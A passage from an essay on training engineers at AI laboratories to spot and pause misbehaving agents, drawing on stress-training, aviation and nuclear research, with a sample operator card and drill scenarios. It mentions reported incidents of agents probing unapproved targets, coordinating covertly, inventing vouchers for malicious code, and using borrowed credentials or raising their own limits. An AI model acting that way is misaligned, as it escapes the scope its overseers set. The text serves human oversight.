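The Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market wherever they are based, according to the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it exempts most research and testing before release, and the listed high-risk uses don't include a cybersecurity evaluation of an unreleased model. An engineer handling an incident like OpenAI's would therefore get little direction from Article 14. Even where it applies, the article sets no probability threshold, time limit or pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance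 with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists deciding when not to use an output among the article's key requirements, and a timed drill could provide some evidence that staff can do this.

### Checklists, and a card for the operator

A rule in a 40-page policy won't help someone who has 30 minutes to act, and stress makes memorised procedures harder to recall. Medicine has tested checklists as a remedy. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe allergic reactions. Each team handled some with a set of crisis checklists and the rest from memory, in random order. Teams missed 6 per cent of the critical steps with the checklists and 23 per cent without them. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97 per cent of participants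 said they would want one used if they were the patient in such a crisis.

That is a large effect on experienced staff, but the trial measured steps completed in a simulator, not whether patients survived. Doctors could also draw on decades of research to decide which steps belonged on the list. An AI checklist would be based on a handful of incidents, and it could lead people to treat a new problem as a familiar one. It should help most with steps that are the same in every incident, such as starting the clock, confirming the stop and calling the right person.

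A one-page card for the engineer on call might read as follows, with the times and names filled in by each laboratory:

1. **Write down the time.** The run will pause at ____ unless you clear the alert.
2. **Pause now** if the agent has reached an outside system without permission, used a password nobody gave it, created an account, or interfered with logs, monitors or the stop command. Pause now if pausing is cheap and you are unsure.
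3. **Check the facts yourself.** What did the agent do, and to which system? Is that system on the approved list? Has any other team reported something similar? Don't rely on the agent's explanation or the alert's label.
4. **Clear the alert only if** you can show that the action, the target and the credentials were all permitted. Knowing which run it came from isn't enough.
5. **If time runs out, pause.** You don't need anyone's permission, and the run's owner can't overrule you.
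6. **Confirm that it stopped.** Look for new activity, other copies of the agent and related runs. Save the logs.
7. **Call** the incident commander on ____, or the deputy on ____. Tell them what you saw, what you did and what you don't know.
8. **Don't restart a real incident.** That takes two other people.

A separate line at the top of the card should name any run that an abrupt pause could damage and give the safe way to stop it. The people who will use the card should try it before it becomes policy, because an instruction that looks clear in a meeting may depend on a password the night shift doesn't have.

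## Stress exposure training and how well it works

Operators may struggle to follow an instruction card if they first use it at three in the morning, with a run's owner arguing in the chat. Stress exposure training tries to prepare them for such conditions in three phases. Trainees learn how stress is likely to affect them, practise the skills they will need, and then use those skills under pressure that rises in steps.

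Practice under calm conditions may not prepare operators to make good decisions under stress. *Stress Exposure Training*, by Driskell and Johnston, cites an experiment by Zakay and Wooler (1984) in which ordinary practice improved people's decisions under normal conditions but not under time pressure.

### From phobias to warships

Stress exposure training grew out of stress inoculation training, which the psychologists Donald Meichenbaum and Roy Cameron developed in the early 1970s to treat phobias. Therapists later used it for pain and anger as well. The therapist explained how stress works, taught coping skills such as relaxation, and then had clients use those skills in imagined or acted scenes that gradually became harder. The idea was that manageable stress would build resistance to more severe stress, much as a vaccine builds resistance to a disease.

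Driskell and Johnston point out that the clinical version relied on a skilled therapist, usually treated one person at a time, and aimed mainly to relieve distress. An AI laboratory would care more about whether an engineer pauses the right run than about whether the engineer feels calm.

The US Navy took up the problem of decision-making under stress after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark failed to stop an attack by an Iraqi aircraft, and 37 sailors died. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy needed crews to respond to real attacks without firing on civilians, and training that simply made them quicker to fire would have made another disaster like the Vincennes more likely. AI laboratories face the same difficulty, because training operators only to stop systems more readily would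 lead to more needless stops as well as fewer missed ones.

*Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) traces the Navy's TADMUS research programme to these two incidents. Klein (2008) writes in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that the Vincennes disaster also drew the Navy to research on how people make decisions in their real jobs. TADMUS researchers mostly studied small teams in a simulated combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew works out which nearby aircraft and ships are dangerous.

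By 1999 the programme had 35 learning objectives for decision-making, 31 for teamwork and 11 for managing stress, according to Johnston, Paris and Smith in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. Teaching them all would have taken about twelve and a half hours, too long for a normal course. For a final trial, the researchers cut the training to five and a half hours and gave priority to decision-making and teamwork. Those priorities seem right for an AI laboratory too, where most of the course should be spent practising the job.

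The US Army still uses the method. *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training* (Johnston and Patton, 2022) studied squads on a three-day course.

### Phase one: telling trainees what to expect

Driskell and Johnston divide the information for trainees into three kinds. The examples here are for an on-call engineer.

| Kind | What it covers | What an instructor might tell the engineer |
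|---|---|---|
| Sensory | How stress feels | Your heart may pound and your mind may go blank for a moment. That is normal, and it doesn't mean you are failing. |
| Procedural | What is likely to happen | Messages will arrive faster than you can read them. The run's owner may ask you to wait, and the log may have gaps. |
| Instrumental | What to do about it | Write down the time, open the list of approved targets, and mute every channel except the incident channel. |

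The sensory part is included because people in unfamiliar, stressful situations tend to overinterpret a racing heart as a sign that something is badly wrong. They then focus on their body when they need that attention for the task. People who can attribute the feeling to a known cause are less distracted by it.

Driskell and Johnston describe a test of all three kinds of information together. Inzana and colleagues (1996) gave people a computer-based decision task under normal or high stress. Some received only general instructions, while others also learned what the stress would be like and how to handle it. Under high stress, the better-informed people were less anxious and more confident, and they made fewer errors. Much of this benefit may have come from the instrumental advice, which told people how to do the task better. Including the other two kinds would take a laboratory little extra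 time, because the whole briefing might last half an hour.

Trainees also have to believe the training is worth their time, so Driskell and Johnston suggest discussing real incidents. An instructor could hand out the timeline of 19 July one line at a time and ask trainees at each line whether they would stop the runs. Nearly all the published cases are missed stops, so the instructor should add alerts from the laboratory's own files that looked alarming but turned out to be harmless.

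### Phase two: practising the skills

Trainees learn each skill calmly before they have to use it under pressure.

**Attention control.** In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet approaching Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that hadn't come on. For about four minutes nobody properly monitored the flight, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades. Attention training teaches people when and why their attention is likely to slip and has them practise bringing it back to the task. Singer and colleagues (1991) found that this training improved performance under noise.

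An engineer could practise reading an agent's log while messages keep arriving. Every five minutes, the instructor would ask which source of evidence the engineer hasn't opened yet. The exercise combines the log and the messages because even long practice at two tasks separately doesn't seem to help people do both at once.

Trainees learn to slow their breathing and relax their muscles. Training should spend only a few minutes on this. Driskell and Johnston report a long-standing criticism that many stress-reduction techniques make people feel less anxious but hardly change how well they perform. One slow breath before opening the log takes little time, but a laboratory shouldn't count a relaxation class as preparation for an incident.

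The Navy's shortened course drew on research into critical thinking by Cohen and colleagues, who developed a method for rechecking a first diagnosis. An officer tells a story that explains the evidence, looks for anything that doesn't fit, and asks what would have to be true to explain it away. The instructor may then say that an infallible crystal ball has shown the story to be false, and ask the officer for another explanation.

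On 27 June, the explanation was that the port sweep came from a known cybersecurity test. If the crystal ball exercise had ruled out an innocent test run, the obvious alternative would have been that the agents in the test had gone beyond their permitted targets. The engineer would then have needed one check to distinguish the two explanations, such as comparing the addresses in the log with the approved list.

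One alternative and one check are probably enough. Driskell and Johnston warn against training people to compare every option when time is short.

**Passing information up unprompted.** In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland while its crew dealt with a landing-gear fault. Investigators blamed a breakdown in teamwork, including the other two crew members' failure to monitor the captain. Driskell, Salas and Johnston later found that stress made members of three-person teams think less about the team and more about their own part of the task. Teams that had learned and practised teamwork skills kept a broader view and performed better under stress.

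A good exercise for AI operators would split the evidence between two people. One sees a port sweep with a plausible explanation, and the other sees agents in separate runs leaving each other messages. Only their combined evidence would justify a broad shutdown. The instructor records whether each person reports their finding before being asked. OpenAI's teams had roughly this problem in May and June.

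Some actions should also become automatic, such as issuing the pause command and confirming that the agent has stopped. Trainees can practice these well past the point where they first get them right, which psychologists call overlearning. Overlearning makes an action more resistant to distraction, but it can also make people rigid. It should not be used for clearing alerts, because engineers should always think before they clear one.

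### Phase three: raising the pressure in steps

The last phase introduces the pressures of the real job a few at a time, which gives trainees a chance to succeed. Driskell and Johnston cite research by Keinan (1988) indicating that stress training works only when trainees get some sense of having mastered the task.

Instructors can raise the demands of an exercise, for instance by shortening the deadline, or raise the consequences of the trainee's performance. *Pressure training for performance domains* (Low, Sandercock and colleagues, 2021), a review of training under pressure, cites a study of netball players in which consequences seemed to increase anxiety more than demands did. The most common method in the reviewed experiments was to have somebody judge the trainee. A laboratory can do that cheaply by asking a respected colleague to watch.

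One possible sequence for an on-call team looks like this:

| Step | The exercise | Pressure added | Ready for the next step when the trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One alert with a complete log | None; the trainee may stop and ask questions | Reaches a decision and can justify it from the evidence |
| 2 | A new alert of the same kind | A 30-minute limit | Decides in time without skipping the checks |
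| 3 | An alert with part of the log missing | Constant messages, and a run owner who wants to continue | Asks for the missing evidence and holds to the stopping rule |
| 4 | Two related alerts, seen by different people | A colleague who doesn't answer, and a senior observer | Shares findings unprompted and uses the deputy's number |
| 5 | Several runs, only some of them dangerous | All of these, with new information arriving late | Stops the right runs and revises a first diagnosis that was wrong |

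Every step should include some harmless alerts. If pressure always comes with a real incident, trainees will learn to press stop whenever they feel stressed.

### Does stress inoculation improve performance?

*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies of the original method, with 1,837 people in total. It reported results as correlations, which the last column converts to standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

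| Outcome | Number of tests | Correlation | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the particular task | 19 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| Less anxiety in general at the time | 40 | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Better performance | 11 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

An effect of 0.6 would put the average trained person at about the 73rd percentile of the untrained group. That is a useful improvement, but it is based on much less evidence than the results for anxiety. The eleven tests of performance came from only seven studies, none of which tested decisions in an emergency. Several concerned students and exams, one computer users and one divers.

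One small study, of a coping programme in a school, raises the average considerably. It had 24 participants, found a correlation of 0.85, and was the only test of performance outside a laboratory. The other ten tests average 0.24, or about half a standard deviation. The correlation was 0.05 in the study of divers, who probably had the most dangerous task.

People also performed better after acting out the skills than after imagining themselves using them, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.16. The school study inflates the first figure, which is still about 0.38 without it. Only three tests covered acted practice, but the comparison gives a laboratory some reason to prefer an exercise with a working stop command to one where engineers only imagine using it.

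Course length made no clear difference to performance, but people who attended more sessions became less anxious. Saunders and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the courses aimed to reduce anxiety. An end-of-course survey in which operators report feeling more confident would therefore be weak evidence that they will make better decisions.

Nine of the eleven performance tests compared trained people with people who had received no attention, so some of the benefit might come from spending time with an instructor. The effect on anxiety was clearly smaller when the comparison group had spent the same amount of time on some other activity. The effect on performance was about the same with either comparison group, but only two tests used the fairer comparison.

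Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether raising stress in steps makes the training work better, but too few of the studies had done this for them to find out. The meta-analysis that people most often cite for the three-phase method therefore provides very little evidence about the third phase.

### Does practice under pressure work better than ordinary practice?

Low and colleagues asked a narrower question that is closer to what a trainer needs to know, whether practising a skill under pressure helps people perform it under pressure. They found 14 experiments, with 394 people in all, that compared a group who had practised under pressure with a group who hadn't, and tested both under pressure. The comparison groups had generally practised just as much, so extra practice can't explain the difference in test results.

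The average effect was 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.37 to 1.34. One study of 92 trainees for a police tactical unit had an especially large effect. Its participants practised hostage rescue and risked hitting a live "hostage" with a soap bullet. Without that study, the average falls to 0.67 and the remaining results are much more consistent. Low and colleagues give the interval for the lower average as 0.41 to 0.94 in the body of the paper, but 0.43 to 1.12 in the abstract. An effect of 0.67 would put the average person who practised under pressure at about the 75th percentile of those who practised calmly.

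Very few of these experiments involved anything like a shutdown decision:

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sporting skill, such as golf putting, darts or free throws | 9 |
| Accuracy with a gun | 3 |
| Predicting where a badminton opponent would serve | 1 |
| Deciding whether to shoot | 1 |

The study of police decisions about whether to shoot is the closest to an operator's problem, because an officer can err by acting or by holding back. The groups that Low and colleagues compared from this study had 34 officers in total, who were not randomly assigned. The title *Persistence of threat-induced errors in police officers' shooting decisions* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2015) suggests that practice did not solve the problem. The benefits for darts and free throws may come from keeping a practised movement steady, but an engineer reading a log makes no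 such movement.

The evidence from the police studies is less certain than the overall average implies. Without the hostage-rescue study, the remaining three have an average effect of 0.63, but the interval runs from −0.14 to 1.39, so they are compatible with no benefit.

In darts and basketball experiments, Oudejans and Pijpers (2009) found that players who had practised under pressure were still anxious in the final test, but performed better than those who hadn't. They seem to have learned to do the task while anxious. In the darts experiment, players who were exposed to pressure without practising their throws under it got worse. A frightening presentation about rogue agents would therefore be a poor substitute for a drill.

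Most of the studies were small, with an average of 28 people, and six of the 14 didn't clearly assign people to groups at random. Participants usually faced the same kind of pressure in the test as in training, so the studies provide little evidence about other kinds. Only one study retested people after a delay, and only one measured performance in real competition. The young cricketers in that study did better than the comparison group, but they had also been trained in mental skills. Low and colleagues searched for studies in August 2019, so their average doesn't include newer ones.

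A laboratory could run a fairer test on its own staff. Two equal groups of operators would spend the same number of hours on the same set of alerts, one working calmly and the other under pressure. A month later, both groups would face a new exercise. But with 20 people in each group, a true effect of 0.67 would reach statistical significance only a little more than half the time. A reliable answer would require about 70 people in all, so several laboratories might have to pool their results.

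### Training teams to share information

The Navy programme's best evidence for teamwork training is more relevant, because the teams had to interpret ambiguous contacts and decide how to respond. In 1999 Entin and Serfaty published a trial in which teams learned to anticipate what their colleagues would need to know. The trained teams improved, both on their earlier scores and compared with untrained teams. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment, in which Green, a naval officer, took part.

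Twelve teams of five, most of them military officers, worked through simulated encounters in the Persian Gulf. Trained observers scored the teams on scales from 1 to 7. Four teams received no significant training between the first and second rounds. Another four learned to recognise signs of stress in one another, offer help and send information before anyone asked for it. They watched acted examples of good and bad teamwork and then practised on the simulator. The last four had the same training, and the officer in charge of each team also gave it a short situation report every three minutes.

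| Teams | Performance before | Performance after | Gain in performance | Gain in teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.56 | 3.58 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Coordination training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Coordination training and situation reports | 4.69 | 5.52 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

A gain of 0.7 or 0.8 on a seven-point scale is encouraging for such a short course. The situation reports may have added very little, since the last two groups improved by almost the same amount. The teams that gave reports also started more than a point ahead.

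The untrained teams didn't get the extra simulator practice, so some of the trained teams' improvement may have come from the practice rather than from what they learned about coordination. Different observers scored the teams at the two sites, and their scores followed noticeably different patterns. Green's analysis also treats two scores from each team as if they came from separate teams, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

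The experiment also did not show that the training protects people against stress. The scenarios meant to be stressful had no significant effect on performance, so the training had no clear loss to prevent. In addition, the observers rated how well the teams worked, so a team could score well and still reach the wrong decision. The scenarios often left it unclear whether a contact had really been hostile.

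Even so, an AI laboratory could copy this part of the Navy's work most easily. The incident commander could give a 20-second report every few minutes on what the agents have done, what the team thinks is happening and what the team will do next. Green warns that such reports can discourage people from disagreeing with the leader, and recommends training them to speak up. On 5 July, a regular report that described "a compromised server" might have made everyone at OpenAI more confident in an incomplete diagnosis. The commander should end each report by asking what doesn't fit the team's explanation, and let the most junior person answer first.

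### How much stress to add

Trainers disagree about how intense an exercise should be and how early the pressure should start. Some researchers have called for full realism, arguing that people need to experience the real conditions before they face them on duty. Others, including Driskell and Johnston, have argued that stress interferes with learning if it comes before trainees know the basics. Driskell and Johnston cite Friedland and Keinan (1986) in support of starting simply when a task is complex.

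Low and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that people may not need to master a skill before practicing it under pressure. Novices in their review gained at least as much from such practice as experienced people did. But all of those novices trained in a single session of putting, darts or climbing. The case for teaching the basics first is stronger for shutdown decisions, because a beginner can attempt a putt without instruction but can't meaningfully attempt a shutdown decision without knowing how to find a run and read its permissions.

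Two medical experiments seem to conflict more directly. DeMaria and colleagues (2010) trained 25 medical students to treat a simulated cardiac arrest, and added emotional stress for about half of them. Six months later, that group did better in a practical test. Fraser and colleagues (2014) had 116 final-year medical students treat a simulated poisoned patient. The patient unexpectedly died for some of the students, and three months later those students were less likely to show that they could manage a similar case.

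The stress came during the task in the first experiment and from the result in the second. DeMaria's students had to carry out a treatment with known steps while upset, which is close to what the darts players did. Fraser's students had to work out what was wrong with the patient, and then saw the patient die. The deaths were assigned at random, so the students could not reliably judge their treatment by the outcome. Some may have concluded that a correct approach was wrong, or been too preoccupied with the death to think about the case. This would fit Keinan's finding about success, though neither experiment was designed to test that explanation.

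The students' preparation may matter too, since those in the cardiac arrest study had already learned a standard procedure they could rely on. The two experiments also differed in size, in the delay before the test and in what the test required. Neither compared several levels of the same kind of stress, so they don't establish a safe level.

In exercises for AI teams, the pressure should therefore come from the job itself, and the trainee's actions should affect the outcome. A run owner who keeps asking for ten more minutes is a fair source of pressure, but a scenario in which the agent breaks into a hospital's network however quickly the trainee pauses it is unsuitable for beginners. Experienced operators do need to practise responding to a failed stop command, but the exercise should leave them another way to contain the agent, and the instructor should tell them afterwards which events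 nobody could have prevented.

The exercises probably don't have to be terrifying. In another experiment with 24 novice darts players, Oudejans and Pijpers (2010) found that practice under mild anxiety helped people keep up their performance when they were more anxious. The study was small and tested a simple skill, but it gives some support to starting with mild stress.

There is even less evidence on how many sessions to hold. In Low and colleagues' review, a single session had an average effect of 0.73 and two to five sessions had 0.72. Longer courses had 0.42, but that figure comes from three studies with very different results. Nearly all the tests came straight after the training, when a short course looks most effective, and skills that people seldom use fade over time.

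Until there is better evidence, instructors can set the level of pressure by watching the trainee. An engineer who reliably checked the approved targets in the calm exercise but forgets to at step 3 has probably faced too much pressure too soon. The instructor should go back a step, let the engineer get it right, and then add one source of pressure instead of three. If the engineer handles step 3 comfortably, repeating it will teach little, so the instructor should make the exercise harder.

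## Preparing for incidents nobody has foreseen

An engineer can complete a stress training course that prepares them for the wrong incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents cooperated through a message board on a software server, and an agent in AISI's test invented people to vouch for malicious code. Few trainers would have included either event in a drill beforehand. The next incident will probably differ from both, so a drill's value depends largely on how well what engineers learn from it applies to events it didn't include.

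Psychologists call it near transfer when training helps people with a task much like the one they practised, and far transfer when it helps with a task that seems quite different. Suppose an engineer has drilled on a port sweep by an agent in a cybersecurity test. The engineer would need near transfer to handle a port sweep by a newer model in another test, and far transfer to handle a customer-service agent that has raised its own spending limit. There is no agreed boundary between the two.

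The port sweep and the spending limit cases differ in surface features, such as the model, the tool and the wording of the alert, but they share an underlying structure because in each a system has acted outside its permitted scope. An engineer who has learned only what a suspicious port sweep looks like will be little better prepared for the spending limit case.

### Working under stress in new conditions

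Drills can teach people to keep working under stress and to work out what is going on. There is modestly encouraging evidence that the ability to work under stress carries over to situations they haven't practiced.

Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, measured how well people performed a laboratory task under stress and how stressed they felt. They did this before stress training, after training designed for that task and stressor, and again with either a new stressor or a new task. The benefits of the training lasted in both cases.

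Driskell and colleagues, quoted in McClernon's *Stress Training Efficacy in an Aviation Context* (2009), thought the training carried over because its structural features still applied when the surface features changed. Structural features are "the underlying principles imparted in training", while surface features include the particular examples and the setting. Someone who has learned to return to the task after a distraction can do so whether the distraction is a loud noise or messages from a run's owner.

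But tasks that people can learn for an experiment usually need little background knowledge, whereas an operator's judgement depends on knowing what agents normally do and which passwords a run should have. The 2001 experiment is therefore some evidence that operators could stay composed in an unfamiliar incident, but hardly any that they would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour.

McClernon's own experiment tested 20 people who had never flown. Half of them practised in a flight simulator with one foot in ice water, and they later flew more accurately under that stress than the others did. The stressor was the same in practice and in the test, so this doesn't show that the benefit extends to new stressors. *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight* (McClernon, McCauley and colleagues, 2011) reports that when novices trained in a simulator were tested in a real aircraft,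 the stress-trained group flew better. But both groups had practised flying and were tested on flying, so this doesn't show that the benefit extends to a different task.

Other results are mixed. Future offshore oil workers given stress training did better than untrained colleagues on one practical task, but about the same on another. *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments* (Driskell and Mullen, 1995) summarises a meta-analysis by Saunders and colleagues, which found no significant evidence that stress inoculation training worked only for certain trainees or settings. However, the meta-analysis included few tests of performance and could easily have missed a real limit.

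Repeating an experiment with experts can show whether results from novices apply to them. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. In the NRC's view, the fourth supported the earlier findings. An AI laboratory could likewise test exercises on students, then repeat them with a few on-call engineers to check the results. Even if the two groups had similar results on routine tasks, they might differ on ambiguous alerts, where experience should matter more.

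### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but often in a form they can predict. Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when an emergency occurred as it had in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when it occurred differently.

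These pilots had just shown that they knew the correct responses, but they had trouble recognising when to use them. Predictable practice gives people little reason to learn that skill. The experiment didn't compare different kinds of training, but the researchers recommend varying the drills.

Predictable practice can also teach people to expect the wrong cause. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* notes that pilots in a simulator quickly take any slight abnormality on take-off for an engine failure, because that is what simulator sessions usually contain. The article also describes a search of a NASA safety database for reports of business jets abandoning a take-off at high speed. Only two of the 175 reports involved engine trouble. People file these reports voluntarily, so the true share may differ, but the gap between what crews rehearse and what happens to them is very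 large.

### Predictable and varied practice compared

Researchers in the Netherlands tested the remedy on twenty airline pilots, who spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a light aircraft. Ten pilots knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated one kind of fault several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. Their faults came in mixed order, with changes in the timing and the wind, and they heard the explanation after a first attempt.

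All the pilots then flew a circuit at a new airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised these faults separately but never together, and nobody had shown them how to land with both.

| Outcome | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
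| Lost control in flight | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Three pilots from the predictable group responded to a loss of control by adding power, which made the problem worse. Pilots from the varied group were no quicker to name the faults, but they used power and speed more effectively and found the events easier to understand. They seem to have learned how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, while the others had learned what to do in a particular run.

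Pilots given varied practice took longer to identify the faults during training, so a trainer who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the wrong one.

The pilots also faced an unrelated fault, in which the airspeed indicator read further and further below the true speed. The groups handled it about equally well. The researchers had included this fault to check that the groups were comparable, and the result suggests that they were. It also suggests that the practice hadn't made pilots better at handling surprises in general, although with ten pilots in each group, a small general benefit could have gone unnoticed. The tests came soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

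### Crews whose procedures didn't fit

Written procedures don't cover every incident. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) analysed 38 runs in training simulators, in which crews at two nuclear plants handled emergencies that the step-by-step procedures covered only partly.

In one emergency, reactor coolant was leaking into a system built for much lower pressure. Some of it flowed into a tank inside the containment building, the tank burst, and radiation alarms went off there. Because of these alarms, crews started the procedure for a leak inside containment before reaching the step that would have identified the real problem. OpenAI's responders were in a similar position on 5 July, when evidence of a compromised server led them to an ordinary security response. Most of the nuclear crews kept looking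 for the source of the leak, using diagrams and alarm printouts as well as the procedures.

In another emergency, the symptoms of a fault had a plausible harmless explanation. Crews were cooling the reactor rapidly, which lowers the pressure, and a leaking valve was lowering it as well. They had to notice that the cooling couldn't account for the whole drop. Most did, but two crews at first attributed all the symptoms to the cooling. The port sweep of 27 June required the same kind of reasoning.

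Crews found it harder to use discretion. At one plant, the procedure let them start a safety system if conditions "degraded", without specifying how far. Starting it would have dealt with the effects of the leak but might have delayed the recovery of normal cooling. Most crews didn't recognise that they had a choice. The majority waited until they reached a more explicit criterion, and few showed signs of weighing the two risks. An operator's card that says "use your judgement" could have the same result if operators have never practised doing so.

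At least one crew misread the event in each scenario, and roughly one in ten crews did overall. Roth and colleagues didn't test any training, so they can't say what would have helped those crews. They suggest exercises in which operators have to distinguish the effects of a known activity from those of a fault, and others in which some steps of the procedure are inappropriate.

### Designing exercises that differ from one another

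Together, these studies support varying the cause of the problem between exercises while keeping the operator's question the same. For people operating AI systems, that question is whether the system had permission for the action, the target and the credentials it used. The correct answer should be yes in some exercises and no in others.

The three invented scenarios below look unrelated, but in each one a reassuring explanation accounts for only part of the evidence, and the rest shows that an agent has exceeded its permissions. Each scenario also has a harmless version that looks almost the same at first.

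| Scenario | First sign | Reassuring explanation | Evidence it doesn't cover | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An online shop's refund agent | Refunds have tripled since morning | Customers are returning a faulty product | The agent raised its own refund limit | A manager raised the limit and recorded it |
| An agent managing a laboratory's training run | The run is using twice its usual number of chips | The run is behind schedule | The agent reserved the extra chips with an engineer's login | The laboratory had approved the extra chips for the agent |
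| An agent tidying a clinic's appointment records | The database is slow at night | The monthly clean-up is under way | The agent is copying records to an outside address | The address belongs to the clinic's approved backup service |

The scenarios also differ in how the agent should be stopped. Pausing the refund agent does the shop little harm, but stopping the clinic's agent halfway through a change could leave appointments missing. A trainee who has learned only one stop command would do well in the first scenario but badly in the third.

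Instructors should also withhold the exact timing of exercises. Even the Dutch pilots in the varied group knew that every practice run would include a fault, and an engineer with a drill scheduled for two o'clock also knows to expect one. A laboratory could announce only that an exercise will take place within the next two weeks, and hold some sessions in which nothing goes wrong. Responders then need a quick way to confirm whether an alert is part of an exercise. Otherwise they might dismiss a real attack as a drill, much as Mythos 5 mistook real targets for simulated ones.

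Some exercises should include an event that no procedure covers. The stop command might depend on a server that the agent now controls, or two instructions on the card might conflict. Trainees should practise saying that the procedure doesn't fit and then choosing the safest action they have the authority to take. At the nuclear plants, supervisors generally asked the whole crew for their views and got the shift supervisor's approval before departing from a step. This is a sensible habit for AI teams when there is time, though an operator should never have to do so before pausing a run.

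Before clearing an alert, trainees should say what would change their mind. In the clinic scenario, an engineer might write, "I think this is the backup. If the address isn't on the backup company's list, I'll pause the agent." This turns a vague suspicion into a check that takes a minute. It also makes bad news harder to explain away, because the engineer has already said what it would mean. No study described here tested this rule by itself, but it follows from what the more successful nuclear crews did and resembles the Navy's exercise in which an officer has to find a second explanation.

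Beginners still need to learn the basics first. The Dutch pilots in the varied group were already professionals, and they got an explanation after each new fault.

### The case against expecting far transfer

Psychologists have doubted for more than a century that training carries over to very different tasks, which they call far transfer. Thorndike and Woodworth argued in 1901 that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share identical elements. On this view, a course meant to teach "good judgement in a crisis" mostly teaches people to handle its own exercises.

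People also overlook similarities that would help them. In the early 1980s, Gick and Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. They then asked them how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also damage healthy tissue. The same idea solves the puzzle, since weak rays from several directions can meet at the tumour. Most people didn't use the story until the experimenters hinted that it was relevant, and an operator won't get such a hint during an incident.

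The results on operators fit this pattern. The Dutch pilots' practice didn't significantly help them with the airspeed fault, and the Berlin students who had seen an aid miss faults were no better at catching its false diagnoses. So a laboratory that drills only on cybersecurity tests shouldn't assume its staff are ready for a misbehaving refund agent.

The best reply is that operators need a modest habit rather than a general talent for crises. In many incidents, they can check whether the system had permission, look for evidence that the first explanation leaves out, and pause the system if doubt remains when time runs out. Trainers can point out the structure these incidents share, so that trainees don't have to discover it. Gick and Holyoak later found that people who compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to use it on the puzzle. Trainees could likewise compare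 the refund agent with the training run and describe in their own words what the two have in common.

Aviation is trying something similar. The airline KLM and the Dutch research centre NLR developed a simple technique for pilots to use after any startle or surprise. They did this for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and put 40 pilots through a session that fits into normal airline training. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, describes a study by Gillen in which 40 two-pilot crews flew one of two different emergencies. Crews trained to handle surprises did about equally well in both, as one would expect if they had learned a general habit, but similar scores are weak evidence of how much the training contributed.

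A good default also reduces how much operators have to carry over from training. Roth and colleagues point out that the nuclear crews who misread the event would still have avoided serious damage to the reactor core. The procedures are based on symptoms, so they would eventually have led the crews to a safe action without a correct diagnosis, though only after conditions had become much worse. A rule that pauses an agent unless someone can clear the alert offers similar protection. The engineer only has to notice that nobody can show the agent's action was allowed, and doesn't have to work out what the agent is trying to do.

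Even this habit will miss some incidents, because an agent can do serious harm with permissions that somebody gave it. An agent with permission to delete old files might delete the only copy of a company's accounts, and an operator who checked the action, the target and the credentials would find nothing wrong. At least one exercise should include this kind of harm, so that operators also learn to ask whether the person who gave the permission would have wanted it used this way.

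## How realistic an exercise has to be

A laboratory that varies its drills can't afford a perfect replica of every system that might misbehave, so it must choose which kinds of realism to pay for. Physical fidelity means trainees see the same screens and handle the same tools as on duty. Functional fidelity means they get the same information and face the same choices, in the same order. Emotional fidelity means they feel similar pressure.

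An exercise can have functional fidelity without replicating the workplace. An instructor could print an agent's log, hand it over page by page, and provide the list of approved targets only if the trainee asks for it. This looks nothing like a night on call, but the trainee has to make the same judgement from the same evidence. A perfect copy of the monitoring screen would make a worse exercise if it highlighted the misbehaving run.

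### Measuring what a simulator saves

Airlines and air forces have long wanted to know whether simulator time is worth its price. In 1971 the aviation psychologist Stanley Roscoe set out a measure now known as the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the amount of real practice that each hour of simulation saves:

ratio = (real hours needed without the simulator − real hours needed after it) / simulator hours

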